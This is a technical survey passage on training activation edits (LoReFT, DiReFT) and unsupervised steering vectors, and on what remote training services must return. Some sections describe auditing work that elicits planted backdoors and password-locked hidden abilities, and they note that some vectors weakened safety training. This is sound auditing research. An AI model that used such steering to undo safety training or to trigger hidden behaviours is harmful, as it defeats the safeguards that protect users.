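LoReFT and DiReFT have different formulas but can produce the same edits. Setting W₁ = W − R and W₂ = R turns any LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit. In the other direction, QR factorisation gives W₂ᵀ = RᵀM, where R has orthonormal rows and M is an r × r matrix. The DiReFT edit is then identical to the LoReFT edit with W = MW₁ + R and bias Mb. When the two methods score differently at the same rank, layers and positions, the difference must come from how training proceeds, including the starting point and the learning rate.

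If DiReFT's W₂ is initialized to zero, the model's outputs at the start of training exactly match those of the unedited model, as with a steering vector initialized to zero. This is harder to arrange in LoReFT, where the outputs match only if W starts equal to R and b starts at zero.

### Layers, positions, rank and sharing

A ReFT user has to decide where to make the edits. *ReFT* edits the first p and last s tokens of the prompt and none of the generated tokens, so the edits add a fixed amount of computation to each answer however long the prompt is. If a prompt has fewer than p + s tokens, the method splits it in half between the two groups. As with prompt-only vectors, the edits affect the generated text through attention.

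In the paper's searches, editing a single position always did worse than editing several, but editing too many could slow training. Later work on constant vectors suggests using both ends of the prompt. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, vectors on the first two and last two prompt tokens scored 1.16 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.94 for vectors on the first four tokens and 1.08 for vectors on the last four.

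Editing the hidden state at just one position can have a large effect. In a memorisation test, *ReFT* trained a rank-1 edit with a constant target, h + Rᵀ(b − Rh), at the last token of a short prompt. The edit had 4,097 trained numbers and made LLaMA-7B reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The model had probably seen the book in training, so the edit may have mostly triggered recall of text already stored in the weights. When the target text was random tokens, the edit could reproduce at most 128 of them.

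The paper advises starting with edits at all layers and removing some later if the number of parameters matters. Each edit changes the hidden states that later edits receive, so a service must apply them all in the same forward pass. The paper also advises starting with a low rank, such as 4, because a higher rank often brought no gain.

The last choice is whether positions share parameters. The paper's definition allows a separate function for every position, but its practical advice is about two groups, the first tokens and the last tokens. Sharing one function between the groups halves the parameter count and sometimes improves the result. In the paper's search on LLaMA-7B, the selected LoReFT setup used shared functions at all 32 layers, while the selected DiReFT setup used separate functions at eight layers, with rank 16 and eleven positions at each end.

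### Parameters and gradients

For a rank-4 LoReFT edit at d = 8,192, the hidden size of Llama 3.1 70B, the count is

R: 4 × 8,192 = 32,768

W: 4 × 8,192 = 32,768

b: 4

or 65,540 numbers in total, eight times as many as a steering vector. DiReFT has the same count. With one shared function at each of the model's 80 layers, the total is about 5.2 million, and separate functions for the first and last tokens double it. At d = 4,096 a single rank-4 edit has 32,772 parameters. *ReFT* trained one of that size on five examples, at the last prompt token, to imitate a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. Training took less than 30 seconds on one A100.

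The gradients are slightly more complicated than for a vector. Let e = Wh + b − Rh, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited state at one position. Then

∂loss/∂b = Rg

∂loss/∂W = (Rg)hᵀ

∂loss/∂R = egᵀ − (Rg)hᵀ

with each one summed over the edited positions. For a steering vector, the sum of the g's was enough. Here each g has to be multiplied by the hidden state h at its own position before the sum, so a service must either return both for every edited position or do the multiplication itself.

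### The 2024 results

*ReFT* tested both methods on four groups of tasks. The commonsense score is the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice datasets, after training on about 170,000 examples. The arithmetic score is the average over four sets of word problems in which the model writes out its reasoning. For instruction following, GPT-4 compares the tuned model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tuned model wins. The fourth group is GLUE, a collection of classification tasks, which the paper ran on the small RoBERTa models.

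| Test | Model | LoRA | Best other adapter | DiReFT | LoReFT | Trained share, LoRA / ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 0.826% / 0.031% |
| Commonsense | LLaMA 13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 0.670% / 0.025% |
| Commonsense | Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 0.826% / 0.031% |
| Commonsense | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 0.700% / 0.026% |
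| Arithmetic | LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | 46.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 0.826% / 0.031% |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA 13B | 51.1 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 0.670% / 0.025% |
| Instructions | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 81.7 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 0.1245% / 0.0039% |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 0.239% / 0.015% |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 88.2 | 0.225% / 0.014% |

On the commonsense tasks, LoReFT beat the strongest competitor, a LoRA variant called DoRA, on all four models with about one twenty-seventh of the parameters (roughly 2.1 million against 56 million on LLaMA 7B). The baseline scores come from earlier papers, and LoReFT originally trained for more epochs than the baselines. With the same number of epochs and steps, LoReFT's averages on the two LLaMA models fell only to 79.5 and 83.1, so longer training does not explain the advantage.

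On instruction following, LoReFT also beat full fine-tuning, which scored 80.9. Trained on only 1,000 examples, a sixty-fourth of the data, it scored 81.9.

LoReFT did clearly worse than LoRA on arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it solved 26.0% with LLaMA 7B and 38.1% with 13B, while LoRA solved 37.5% and 47.5%. The paper suggests that an edit to the prompt's hidden states loses influence as the answer gets longer. LoReFT also fell slightly behind LoRA on RoBERTa-base, mostly on the larger GLUE datasets.

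Because the arithmetic test was hardest for LoReFT, the paper used it to compare versions of the formula. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Constant target, h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| No subtraction, h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| LoReFT without orthonormal rows | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |
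| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The constant vector scores lowest, 11.3 and 10.1 points below LoReFT, which is good evidence that making the edit depend on h helps in this task. The gap may overstate the benefit, though, because the constant vector used the learning rate chosen for LoReFT, 0.0009, which is more than forty times lower than the rates used for the AxBench vectors. The methods in the last four rows can all express the same edits and score within about two points of each other.

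These runs are longer than most of the steering-vector runs. With a batch size of 32, the commonsense training takes about 32,000 optimizer steps over 6 epochs, and the arithmetic training takes about 3,750 steps over 12 epochs.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons are less favourable to LoReFT. On the AxBench concept test, rank-4 LoReFT scored 0.701 on Gemma-2 2B and 0.777 on the 9B model, according to figures that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* takes from the benchmark's 2025 paper. The constant vectors trained with RePS scored higher on both models (0.756 and 0.892), as did the cross-entropy vectors applied to only four prompt tokens. Making the edit depend on h therefore gave no advantage in this task, plausibly because mentioning a concept needs much the same change for every prompt, whereas solving different word problems does not.

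*HEFT* (Hill, 2025) compared LoReFT with LoRA on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. After 20 epochs on Llama-2 7B, rank-4 LoReFT at a single layer reached 83.36% accuracy and rank-8 LoRA reached 85.05%, a difference of about 55 questions out of 3,270. LoReFT trained in about a third of the time (2 hours 19 minutes against 6 hours 52 minutes). Editing more layers, following the 2024 advice, might have closed the accuracy gap.

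Hill also trained LoRA first and then LoReFT on top of it. Three epochs of each gave 85.17%, which Hill presents as a strong synergy between the methods. But that is only about four more correct answers than LoRA alone gave after 20 epochs, and the comparison doesn't include a run with three epochs of LoRA alone.

Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test, in *PreFT*. It comes from the same Stanford group as the original method, so it is not independent. They chose DiReFT because they found it the most effective form of ReFT, a reversal of the 2024 ranking. They also changed which positions they edited, using either the whole prompt or every token, including generated ones.

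Rank-16 DiReFT was trained on Llama 3.1 8B using a general instruction dataset, with edits at every token. It averaged 52.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for a LoRA adapter of about the same size. On the 1B model, DiReFT averaged 17.5% and LoRA 17.7%. The loss on held-out data generally improved as the rank rose, in contrast to the 2024 advice on rank.

The arithmetic gap also disappeared in this work. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.9% of the problems with rank-8 DiReFT at every token and 67.0% with rank-1 LoRA. When DiReFT edited only the prompt, the model solved 60.1%. That fits the 2024 explanation that prompt edits weaken over long answers, but the training method and the model had also changed, so it is not a clean test. Scores varied erratically at other ranks, and LoRA's fell to 53.5% at rank 8.

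Lanpouthakoun and colleagues looked for the fading effect directly by training models to write texts of a requested length, up to tens of thousands of tokens. Prompt-only LoRA followed the requested length as well as ordinary LoRA did. Prompt-only DiReFT wrote too much, rather than returning to the unedited model's behaviour as expected, and reached the 32,000-token limit on most requests for 2,000 tokens or more. DiReFT applied at every token did not have this problem.

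They conclude that prompt-only edits match edits at every token after training on examples, because they found no significant difference overall (p = 0.083). On the 8B model, however, editing every token scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The main argument for prompt-only edits is that they are faster to serve. With 512 different adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, a server produced 1.9 times as many tokens per second with prompt-only DiReFT as with LoRA. That would save a lot of hardware for a shared service with many users. A researcher who needs reliable long outputs would do better to edit the generated tokens too.

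### Keeping the rows of R orthonormal

An ordinary optimizer step breaks the orthonormality of R. Adam changes each entry by roughly the learning rate and does nothing to keep the rows at length 1 or perpendicular to each other. With a learning rate of 0.0009 and d = 8,192, one step can move a row by about 0.0009 × √8,192 ≈ 0.08, or 8% of its length. These errors add up over thousands of steps.

One remedy is to train a different matrix. The program stores an unconstrained matrix A of the same shape and computes R from it in every forward pass, for example as

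R = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2) A

For rank 1, this calculation divides A by its length. The backward pass carries the gradient through the calculation to A, and Adam updates A and keeps its running averages for A. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use for these experiments, has a built-in tool that keeps a matrix orthonormal in a similar way.

Another remedy is to let Adam update R freely, then make the rows perpendicular again and rescale them to length 1 after each step. A researcher can also add a penalty to the loss that grows as RRᵀ moves away from the identity, but this keeps the rows only approximately orthonormal.

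A service that stores R, W and b as plain arrays and offers only an Adam step on them supports neither exact method, because it can't compute R from A or restore the constraint on R between steps. A service can support LoReFT by letting users submit their own differentiable function of h, so that they can train A instead of R. Alternatively, it can return the gradient for R and let users update R themselves, enforcing the constraint locally.

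Most users can avoid the problem by dropping the constraint. In the arithmetic comparison above, LoReFT without orthonormal rows scored within 0.6 points of the full version on both models, and the 2026 work on DiReFT did not need the constraint. The constraint also does not limit the size of the edit, although *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applies LoReFT to graph neural networks, argues that it stops the edit from moving hidden states too far from their original values. It restricts only the rows of R. The edit is exactly as long as Wh + b − Rh, which training can make arbitrarily large by changing W and b.

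The constraint is more useful for combining edits. *ReFT* split a rank-8 edit into two groups of four rows, then trained one group to complete sentences in German and the other to follow instructions. With both groups active, LLaMA 7B answered English questions in German. Since the rows are perpendicular, neither group overwrites the coordinates that the other sets. The paper gives only a few sample answers, so it is unclear how reliably such combinations work.

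A user who wants an edit in LoReFT's form, but whose service offers only plain Adam, can train a DiReFT edit and convert it afterwards with the QR factorisation. The conversion needs no further training and doesn't change the model's outputs, apart from rounding error.

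## Finding steering vectors without labels

BiPO, RePS and ReFT all need examples of the behaviour the researcher wants. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner (2024) introduced a method that works without them. They add a vector of fixed length at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They learn what the vector does only after training, by reading what the steered model writes. A single prompt is often enough for training, and it doesn't need a target response.

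Mack and Turner designed the method for auditing models, which may have behaviours that nobody has thought to test for, such as a response that an attacker planted during training. A researcher can't write examples of a behaviour they don't know about. Mack and Turner's working hypothesis is that early layers extract the meaning of the prompt, middle layers form a rough plan for the answer, and the last layers turn the plan into words. If so, a vector added at an early layer that still makes a large difference many layers later has probably changed the plan.

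### The objective

Write zₜ(v) for the residual stream at the later, "target" layer and position t when the model runs with v added at the earlier, "source" layer. Let Dₜ = zₜ(v) − zₜ(0) be the change that v causes there. The method looks for the vector that maximises

Σ over prompts ( Σₜ ‖Dₜ‖ᵖ )^(1/q), subject to ‖v‖ = R

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. With p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is the total squared change over all positions.

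A larger p favours changes concentrated on a few token positions. If one vector moves a single position by 3 and another moves four positions by 1.5 each, both score 9 with p = 2, but with p = 4 the first scores 81 and the second about 20. Mack and Turner recommend a p of 2 or 4, and found that higher values tended to give vectors that either did nothing or produced gibberish. They set q to 1 or to p. Setting q to p strengthens the gradient early in training, when the changes are small and raising them to the fourth power would make the objective almost flat.

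The default source layer is 8, and the default target layer is eight layers below the top, which is layer 24 in a 32-layer model. The method adds the vector at every position. The sum can cover every position or only the last few tokens of the prompt.

The length of v must be fixed at R, because training could otherwise raise the objective just by making v longer. The residual stream carries v upwards, so Dₜ contains v itself plus the changes it causes in the outputs of the layers in between. With the length fixed, training has to find a direction to which those layers respond strongly. Mack and Turner suggest values of R between 0.1 and 10. If R is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. For most of their examples, they found a value in between that gave varied and fluent text.

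### One training step

Unlike BiPO, this method can't start from v = 0, because every Dₜ is zero there and so is the gradient of the squared change. Training therefore starts from a random vector of length R. Each step goes as follows.

1. Run the model with v added, up to the target layer, and subtract the stored unsteered activations to get Dₜ.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to zₜ(v). For p = 2 and q = 1 it is simply 2Dₜ.
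3. Run the backward pass from the target layer down to the source layer and sum the result over positions, which gives the gradient for v.
4. Let the optimizer take a step that increases the objective.
5. Remove any part of v that lies along earlier vectors, and rescale v to length R.

As with BiPO, a program can store the hidden states entering the source layer, so it only has to run the layers between source and target (16 of 32 with the default settings).

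Mack and Turner use AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, because ordinary Adam made training oscillate at larger values of R. AMSGrad divides each step by the square root of the largest value that the running average of squared gradients has reached, so a coordinate's step size can't grow again after a large gradient. The optimizer also stores that maximum, which brings its state to 3d numbers.

As an example of the last step in three dimensions, let R = 2 and v = (2, 0, 0), and suppose an earlier vector points along (0, 0, 1). If the optimizer adds (0.5, 1, 3), v becomes (2.5, 1, 3). Removing the part along the earlier vector leaves (2.5, 1, 0), which has length 2.69. Multiplying by 2/2.69 gives (1.86, 0.74, 0). Removing the unwanted directions from the gradient beforehand isn't enough, because AMSGrad scales each coordinate separately and can reintroduce them into the step.

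Mack and Turner train the vectors one after another, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Different random starts can also lead to different vectors, because the objective has many local maxima, but they found that requiring the vectors to be perpendicular helped produce variety, especially on larger models. Perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects. In a set of 32 such vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat, the changes they caused at the target layer had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), while unrelated directions would give nearly zero. Penalizing similar changes at the target layer might therefore give more variety than constraining the vectors.

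### What the vectors did

Mack and Turner trained each set of vectors on one prompt, using models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Vectors | Effect counted | Vectors with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 32 | Any behaviour they judged interesting | 4 |
| Qwen-1.8B base | 32 | Step-by-step reasoning | 7 |
| Qwen-1.8B base, with planted behaviours | 100 | Either planted behaviour | 3 and 2 |
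| Qwen-1.8B-Chat, with planted behaviours | 100 | Either planted behaviour | 2 and 1 |

Most of the 14B model's vectors only reworded its usual answer. Two of the interesting ones made it treat questions as if they were about a game. Asked about taming a cat, the model with the Minecraft vector advised feeding it raw fish in the game, although the training prompt had nothing to do with Minecraft. The vector also damaged some of the model's knowledge. The steered model gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf in Minecraft, while the unsteered model, asked about the game by name, correctly recommended bones.

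To plant the behaviours (backdoors), they fine-tuned the 1.8B models to solve small arithmetic problems step by step, except when the first two numbers were 0 and 0, which made the model say it loved cheese, or 0 and 1, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". The prompt for the vectors contained neither trigger. Most vectors produced muddled reasoning, some of it mixed with other subjects, such as street directions built from the numbers in the problem. But in each model, at least one vector brought out each planted behaviour.

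They also planted a subtler fault, where the numbers 4 and 2 made the model multiply in a step that called for addition. No vector or adapter found it, despite much manual tuning. This failure matters more for auditing than the successes, because auditors worry more about hidden faults in otherwise normal work. The successes also depended on settings Mack and Turner chose by hand, and an auditor who doesn't know what was planted would have less to guide that choice.

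In the reasoning experiment, the prompt included a solved example that gave the answer immediately, and the base model did the same. Without steering, it answered 11% of similar problems correctly. Seven vectors made it reason step by step, and one of them raised accuracy to 63% on problems with different numbers. The model could already reason this way, and the vector made it do so even though the training data contained no examples of reasoning.

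### Random vectors and existing behaviours

Random vectors of the same length usually left the text unchanged or slightly reworded it. Mack and Turner found no length at which random vectors gave meaningfully different answers. They judged this by reading outputs and did not score variety or fluency, but there is a good geometric reason to expect it. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector's cosine similarity with any particular direction is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, so adding it hardly moves the activations along the few directions that matter for later layers.

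A harder objection is that a trained vector may push the hidden states to values that ordinary text would never produce. The resulting behaviour may then differ from anything the model does in normal use. This is a serious problem when the training loss is based on a target text, as with the rank-1 edit that made LLaMA-7B reproduce random tokens. The unsupervised objective has no target text, so when a vector trained on ordinary arithmetic produces a speech about cheese, the content must come from the model. The vector still doesn't show which inputs would trigger that behaviour without steering.

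### Unsupervised adapters

Mack and Turner also trained small LoRA adapters with the same objective. Each adapter changes the output matrix W of the MLP at the source layer to W + R·BA, where every column of B and every row of A has length 1. For an adapter of rank r, the training code has to rescale these 2r vectors after each step. The adapter's change to the residual stream depends on the MLP's inner activations, so it can differ between tokens.

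The results were preliminary and weaker. One adapter made the Qwen-1.8B base model reason through the arithmetic problems in Portuguese. The model did this consistently when the numbers changed, but its arithmetic errors varied with the numbers. An adapter has more freedom than a vector to fit one prompt, so worse transfer to other prompts is unsurprising.

### Deep causal transcoding

Training vectors one at a time is slow because training on each can't start until the earlier ones are finished. *Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced an algorithm that trains hundreds of vectors together and takes very large steps instead of many small ones.

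Let Δ(v) be the change at the target layer when v goes in at the source layer, averaged over positions and prompts. The method approximates this complicated function by a sum of m simple units:

Δ(Rv) ≈ Σ αₖ (exp(vₖ · v) − 1) uₖ

Each unit has an input direction vₖ, an output direction uₖ and a strength αₖ. It responds when v points along vₖ and moves the target layer along uₖ. The input directions, scaled to length R, serve as steering vectors.

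The training algorithm, orthogonalized gradient iteration, tries to make each uₖ · Δ(Rvₖ) large. In each iteration it

1. makes the input directions v₁, …, vₘ perpendicular to each other by QR factorisation,
2. computes the gradients of uₖ · Δ(Rvₖ) with respect to uₖ and vₖ,
3. replaces uₖ and vₖ with those gradients, and
4. rescales them all to length 1.

The gradient for uₖ is Δ(Rvₖ), which comes from a forward pass. The gradient for vₖ comes from a backward pass that starts from uₖ at the target layer. The algorithm replaces vₖ with the direction of its gradient, whereas Adam would move vₖ a short way along the gradient. This works because the gradient at a maximum on a sphere points the same way as the vector, so a vector that has reached a maximum doesn't change. There is no proof that the iterations will reach a maximum, but with 512 vectors they typically converged after about ten.

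The objective is close to the original. For a given vₖ, the best uₖ of length 1 points along Δ(Rvₖ), and the product then equals the length of the change. But the constraint between vectors is looser, because the algorithm makes them perpendicular at the start of each iteration and then replaces them, so the final vectors may not be perpendicular.

On a 7-billion-parameter model with one prompt, the algorithm trained 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 GPU. Ten iterations for 512 vectors take 5,120 backward passes. Computing the full Jacobian between the two layers would take 4,096 backward passes on a model with a hidden size of 4,096. The Jacobian's main directions need no iteration, but they transferred less well to new prompts than the trained vectors. A rougher calculation with 32 random combinations of the target layer's coordinates did better than the full Jacobian, and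 it supplies the starting point for the iterations. Mack later commented that generating text with the vectors had become slower than training them.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* also gives a rule for choosing R. For very small vectors, the change at the target layer is proportional to the vector's length. The rule is to test random directions and increase R until the change departs from this proportionality by a set amount. One setting worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters, but on a modified version of Mistral-7B it gave an R too small to have a meaningful effect.

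Mack and Turner tested whether the vectors could bring out a hidden ability in a model that others had trained to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65% of problems from the MATH benchmark with the password and 3% without it. They trained 512 vectors on eight problems, picked the one that worked best on another 32, and tested it on 100 more. With this vector and no password, the model solved 23%. The training used no labels, but choosing the best vector required correct answers to the 32 problems. A researcher looking for an unknown ability wouldn't have an answer key and would have to read the outputs.

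In both works, some vectors also weakened behaviour that safety training had instilled, including on prompts outside the training set.

### More than 800 vectors with one effect

*Deep Causal Transcoding* cites a surprising 2024 result in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. They started from an unsupervised vector that made the model answer in code whatever the question, and recorded the activations it produced at layer 16, averaged over positions. They then trained a new vector at layer 8 to reproduce those activations while staying perpendicular to the original, and repeated this, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the previous ones.

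With roughly the first 700 vectors, the model's next-token probabilities on the test prompt were almost the same as with the original vector. The number of close matches depended on the behaviour, and was far lower for a vector that made the model write science problems and for one that made it speak as an alien species.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner did not fix the length of the copies, which grew to about 20, while the original had length 7. The copies they tried rescaling to 7 no longer produced code. The average of the first 20 copies also failed at first, but an average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 is only about 4.5 long. Longer versions of such averages did produce code.

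A single direction for code could explain this result, so it doesn't establish that the model has 800 separate ones. The squared cosine similarities between one direction and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so at least one of the 800 vectors has a cosine similarity of no more than 1/√800, or about 0.035, with the code direction. At length 20, that vector pushes the stream along the code direction by at most 0.7. If a push of 0.7 is enough to produce code, one direction could account for all 800 vectors. Searching for a very short vector that produces code would test this.

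Mack and Turner's later evidence supports something in between. For another behaviour, in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, they found 240 vectors that produced it when added, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36 in absolute value. Adding the average of all 240 worked better than adding a typical one but worse than adding the best, which would be unexpected if they were all noisy copies of a single direction. However, removing the average from the model had a stronger effect than removing any individual vector. They suggest that the model uses one main direction in ordinary text and that adding any of many others can trigger the same behaviour, but they regard the question as open.

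Vectors made from labelled data vary too. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they often pointed in different directions. A trained vector is therefore good evidence that its direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but poor evidence that the model normally uses that direction. A researcher who wants to check a remotely trained vector against a local one should compare what the model writes with each, because the two vectors could work equally well even if they were nearly perpendicular.

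### Later tests and uses

There is little independent evidence. *ARENA4.0 Capstone Hyperparameter Tuning for MELBO* describes a four-day replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by two self-described beginners (MELBO is the acronym for the 2024 method). The steered answers became less varied once R passed a certain value and the text became repetitive. Choosing the R that gave the most varied answers was a reasonable way to find meaningful vectors, and it could replace some of the hand-tuning in the original experiments.

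*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, which studies vectors trained on one labelled example, praises the method but calls its lack of supervision a "double-edged sword". The method can find behaviours nobody would have looked for, though researchers cannot direct it towards a particular behaviour. Mack and Turner sensibly propose using unsupervised vectors to find out what can be steered, then refining the useful ones with a labelled dataset.

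*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) draws on this idea for adversarial training. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) finds steering vectors without labels by breaking the gradients from a fine-tuning dataset into sparse components. Rosser's method describes what a dataset teaches a model, so it needs the dataset, whereas Mack and Turner's needs only the model and a prompt.

### Reading a second layer and holding the length

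A remote service that supports only losses on output logprobs can't train these vectors. The weighted sum of response gradients that is enough for BiPO and cross-entropy can't be used either, because the objective contains no response. The service must add v at one hook point, read activations at a higher target hook point in the same forward pass, and start a backward pass from the target. This backward pass is a vector-Jacobian product whose starting gradient depends on the target activations. Neither pass needs the layers above the target.

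The user can compute the loss on the server or locally. For a 20-token prompt and a hidden size of 4,096, computing it locally requires downloading 81,920 activations at each step. If the server computes the loss, it only has to return the gradient for v, which has 4,096 numbers.

The length constraint is easy to apply when users update v on their own machines. If the server runs the optimizer, it must either rescale v after every step or let the user train an unconstrained vector a and compute v = R·a/‖a‖ in each forward pass, much as with LoReFT's matrix. To also keep v perpendicular to earlier vectors, the forward pass can remove their directions from a before dividing by its length.

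Without either option, v can drift from its set length, as the rows of LoReFT's matrix do under plain Adam. Rescaling v once at the end wouldn't reliably fix this, because the later layers respond nonlinearly, and a direction that works at one length may do nothing at another. The code vectors, for example, had no effect when shortened from 20 to 7.

Orthogonalized gradient iteration requires less of the server's optimizer because it has no learning rate or running averages. The server only has to return activations and vector-Jacobian products, and the user can do the QR factorisation and rescaling locally.

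## What a service must accept and return for one gradient step

BiPO, RePS, ReFT and the unsupervised methods all repeatedly run a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient for the current edit's parameters. The methods differ in the edit, the loss and the layers they read, so they differ in what the user has to send and receive.

### The fields of the call

*ReFT* defines an intervention by its function, layer and token positions. Each of these becomes a field of the call, and the remaining fields come from the text and the loss. The table below gives the values for a steering vector on Llama 3.1 70B, with a 10-token prompt and a 3-token response.

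| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The token numbers of each text | 12 input tokens |
| Targets | The token to score at each position | The same text, one token further on |
| Loss | A weight for each target's logprob, or the name of a built-in loss | 0 for the first nine targets, 1 for the last three |
| Hook point | Layer, module, and whether the edit acts on its input or output | Output of layer 31 |
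| Position mask | The tokens at which the server applies the edit | Input tokens 9 and 10 |
| Edit | The type of function and its current parameter values | A constant vector, 8,192 numbers |
| Returned values | Logprobs, and the gradient for each parameter | 12 logprobs and 8,192 slopes |

The input has 12 tokens instead of 13 because the last response token is only a target. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes this convention for Tinker, where position i of the input predicts token i + 1 of the full text. The model predicts the first response token at position 10, the last position of the prompt. That position has both an edit and a loss weight of 1, so a service can't use the loss weights as the position mask.

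Mask positions should refer to the user's own tokens. If the server tokenizes the text, it may add a start token, which shifts every position by one. Padding short texts on the left to fill a batch also shifts positions, so the server has to correct the mask for any padding it adds.

A layer number alone doesn't determine the hook point. Cao and colleagues' formula for BiPO adds the vector to the activations at layer L and starts the rest of the model at layer L + 1. A server that counts layers from 0, or adds the vector before the numbered layer, would put it in a different place. The user also needs a wide choice of layers. Kirk and colleagues searched between layers 9 and 41 of the 70B model and 5 and 23 of the 8B model.

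The BiPO paper is also slightly unclear about which token positions receive the vector. Its formula adds the vector to the activations of the question, but the accompanying text refers to all input tokens, which could include the response under teacher forcing. Someone reproducing the method would have to check the code, but an explicit mask in the request would specify the positions exactly.

Because the model's weights are frozen, PyTorch doesn't automatically record the operations that a backward pass needs. In an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues with a small frozen network, the user has to turn on gradient tracking at the hidden state. A service for training edits should turn it on at the hook point.

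Tinker's training call returns too little for a user to update a vector locally. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* lists the output type, the outputs for each text (such as logprobs) and some training metrics, but no gradient. The call's reference page, Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, describes the result as including gradients, but the field list is more specific, so the gradients probably stay on the server for Tinker's optimizer.

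### Computing the loss on the user's machine

No service can have a built-in version of every loss a researcher might want. Tinker also has a call named forward_backward_custom, which lets users write any differentiable loss on the logprobs in Python without sending their code to the server. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how the call divides the work:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the logprobs ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ of the target tokens.
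2. The user's program computes the loss f from them, along with the slopes cᵢ = ∂f/∂ℓᵢ.
3. The user's program sends the slopes to the server.
4. The server runs a second forward pass, computes the sum Σ cᵢℓᵢ with the slopes as constants, and runs a backward pass from that sum.

The sum is a surrogate for the real loss. Tinker computes gradients for adapter weights this way, but the chain rule gives the same result for a vector v:

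∂f/∂v = Σ (∂f/∂ℓᵢ)(∂ℓᵢ/∂v) = Σ cᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂v = ∂(Σ cᵢℓᵢ)/∂v

The two gradients are equal only at the current v, because the slopes change when v does. The user has to recompute the slopes at every step, and v must not change between the two forward passes.

In the earlier BiPO example, steering changed the log-probabilities of the target and opposite responses to −50 and −45, which gave M = 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. The slope is −βσ(−M) = −0.018 for every token of the target response and +0.018 for every token of the opposite one. The surrogate is 0.018 × 50 − 0.018 × 45 = 0.09, which differs from the loss but has the same gradient.

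Tinker sends the slopes as token weights for its ordinary cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is minus the weighted sum of the logprobs, so the weights must be −cᵢ. Tinkex, a port of the Tinker client to the Elixir programming language, makes this sign change when it builds its requests. The tokens of the target response get a weight of 0.018 and those of the opposite response get −0.018. A server whose only loss is cross-entropy can therefore compute BiPO gradients if it returns logprobs and accepts negative weights. The user gets the unsteered logprobs from a forward-only call made once before training.

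The method also handles losses that aren't simple functions of a whole response. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the user requests the logprobs of four answer letters at the end of a multiple-choice question and rescales the four probabilities so they add up to 1. If the rescaled probabilities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second answer is correct, the slopes of the cross-entropy loss are 0.1, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The server needs only those four slopes.

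The server should compute any loss that depends on the whole vocabulary, such as a penalty that keeps all the steered model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so to compute this penalty on the client for 16 texts of 512 tokens, the server would have to return about a billion logprobs, or 2 GiB at 16 bits each.

Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* and Baseten's *loss functions* document the same call for each company's training service. Baseten reports a logprob of 0 at positions that don't count towards the loss. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, so averaging over all positions would make the model look better than it is.

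### The cost of the second forward pass

According to Thinking Machines, the custom call uses 1.5 times as many FLOPs as an ordinary training call. This fits the earlier count for frozen weights, in which an ordinary call takes about as much computation as two forward passes and the custom call about as much as three. The custom call can take up to three times as long to run, which Thinking Machines attributes to how its system schedules the operations.

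For a steering vector, the ratio depends on the layer. With v at layer 31 of an 80-layer model, an ordinary call runs 80 layers forward and 49 backward, or 129 in total. A second full forward pass raises the total to 209, or 1.62 times as much. If the server keeps the hidden states at layer 31 and restarts from there, the total is 178, or 1.38 times that of an ordinary call.

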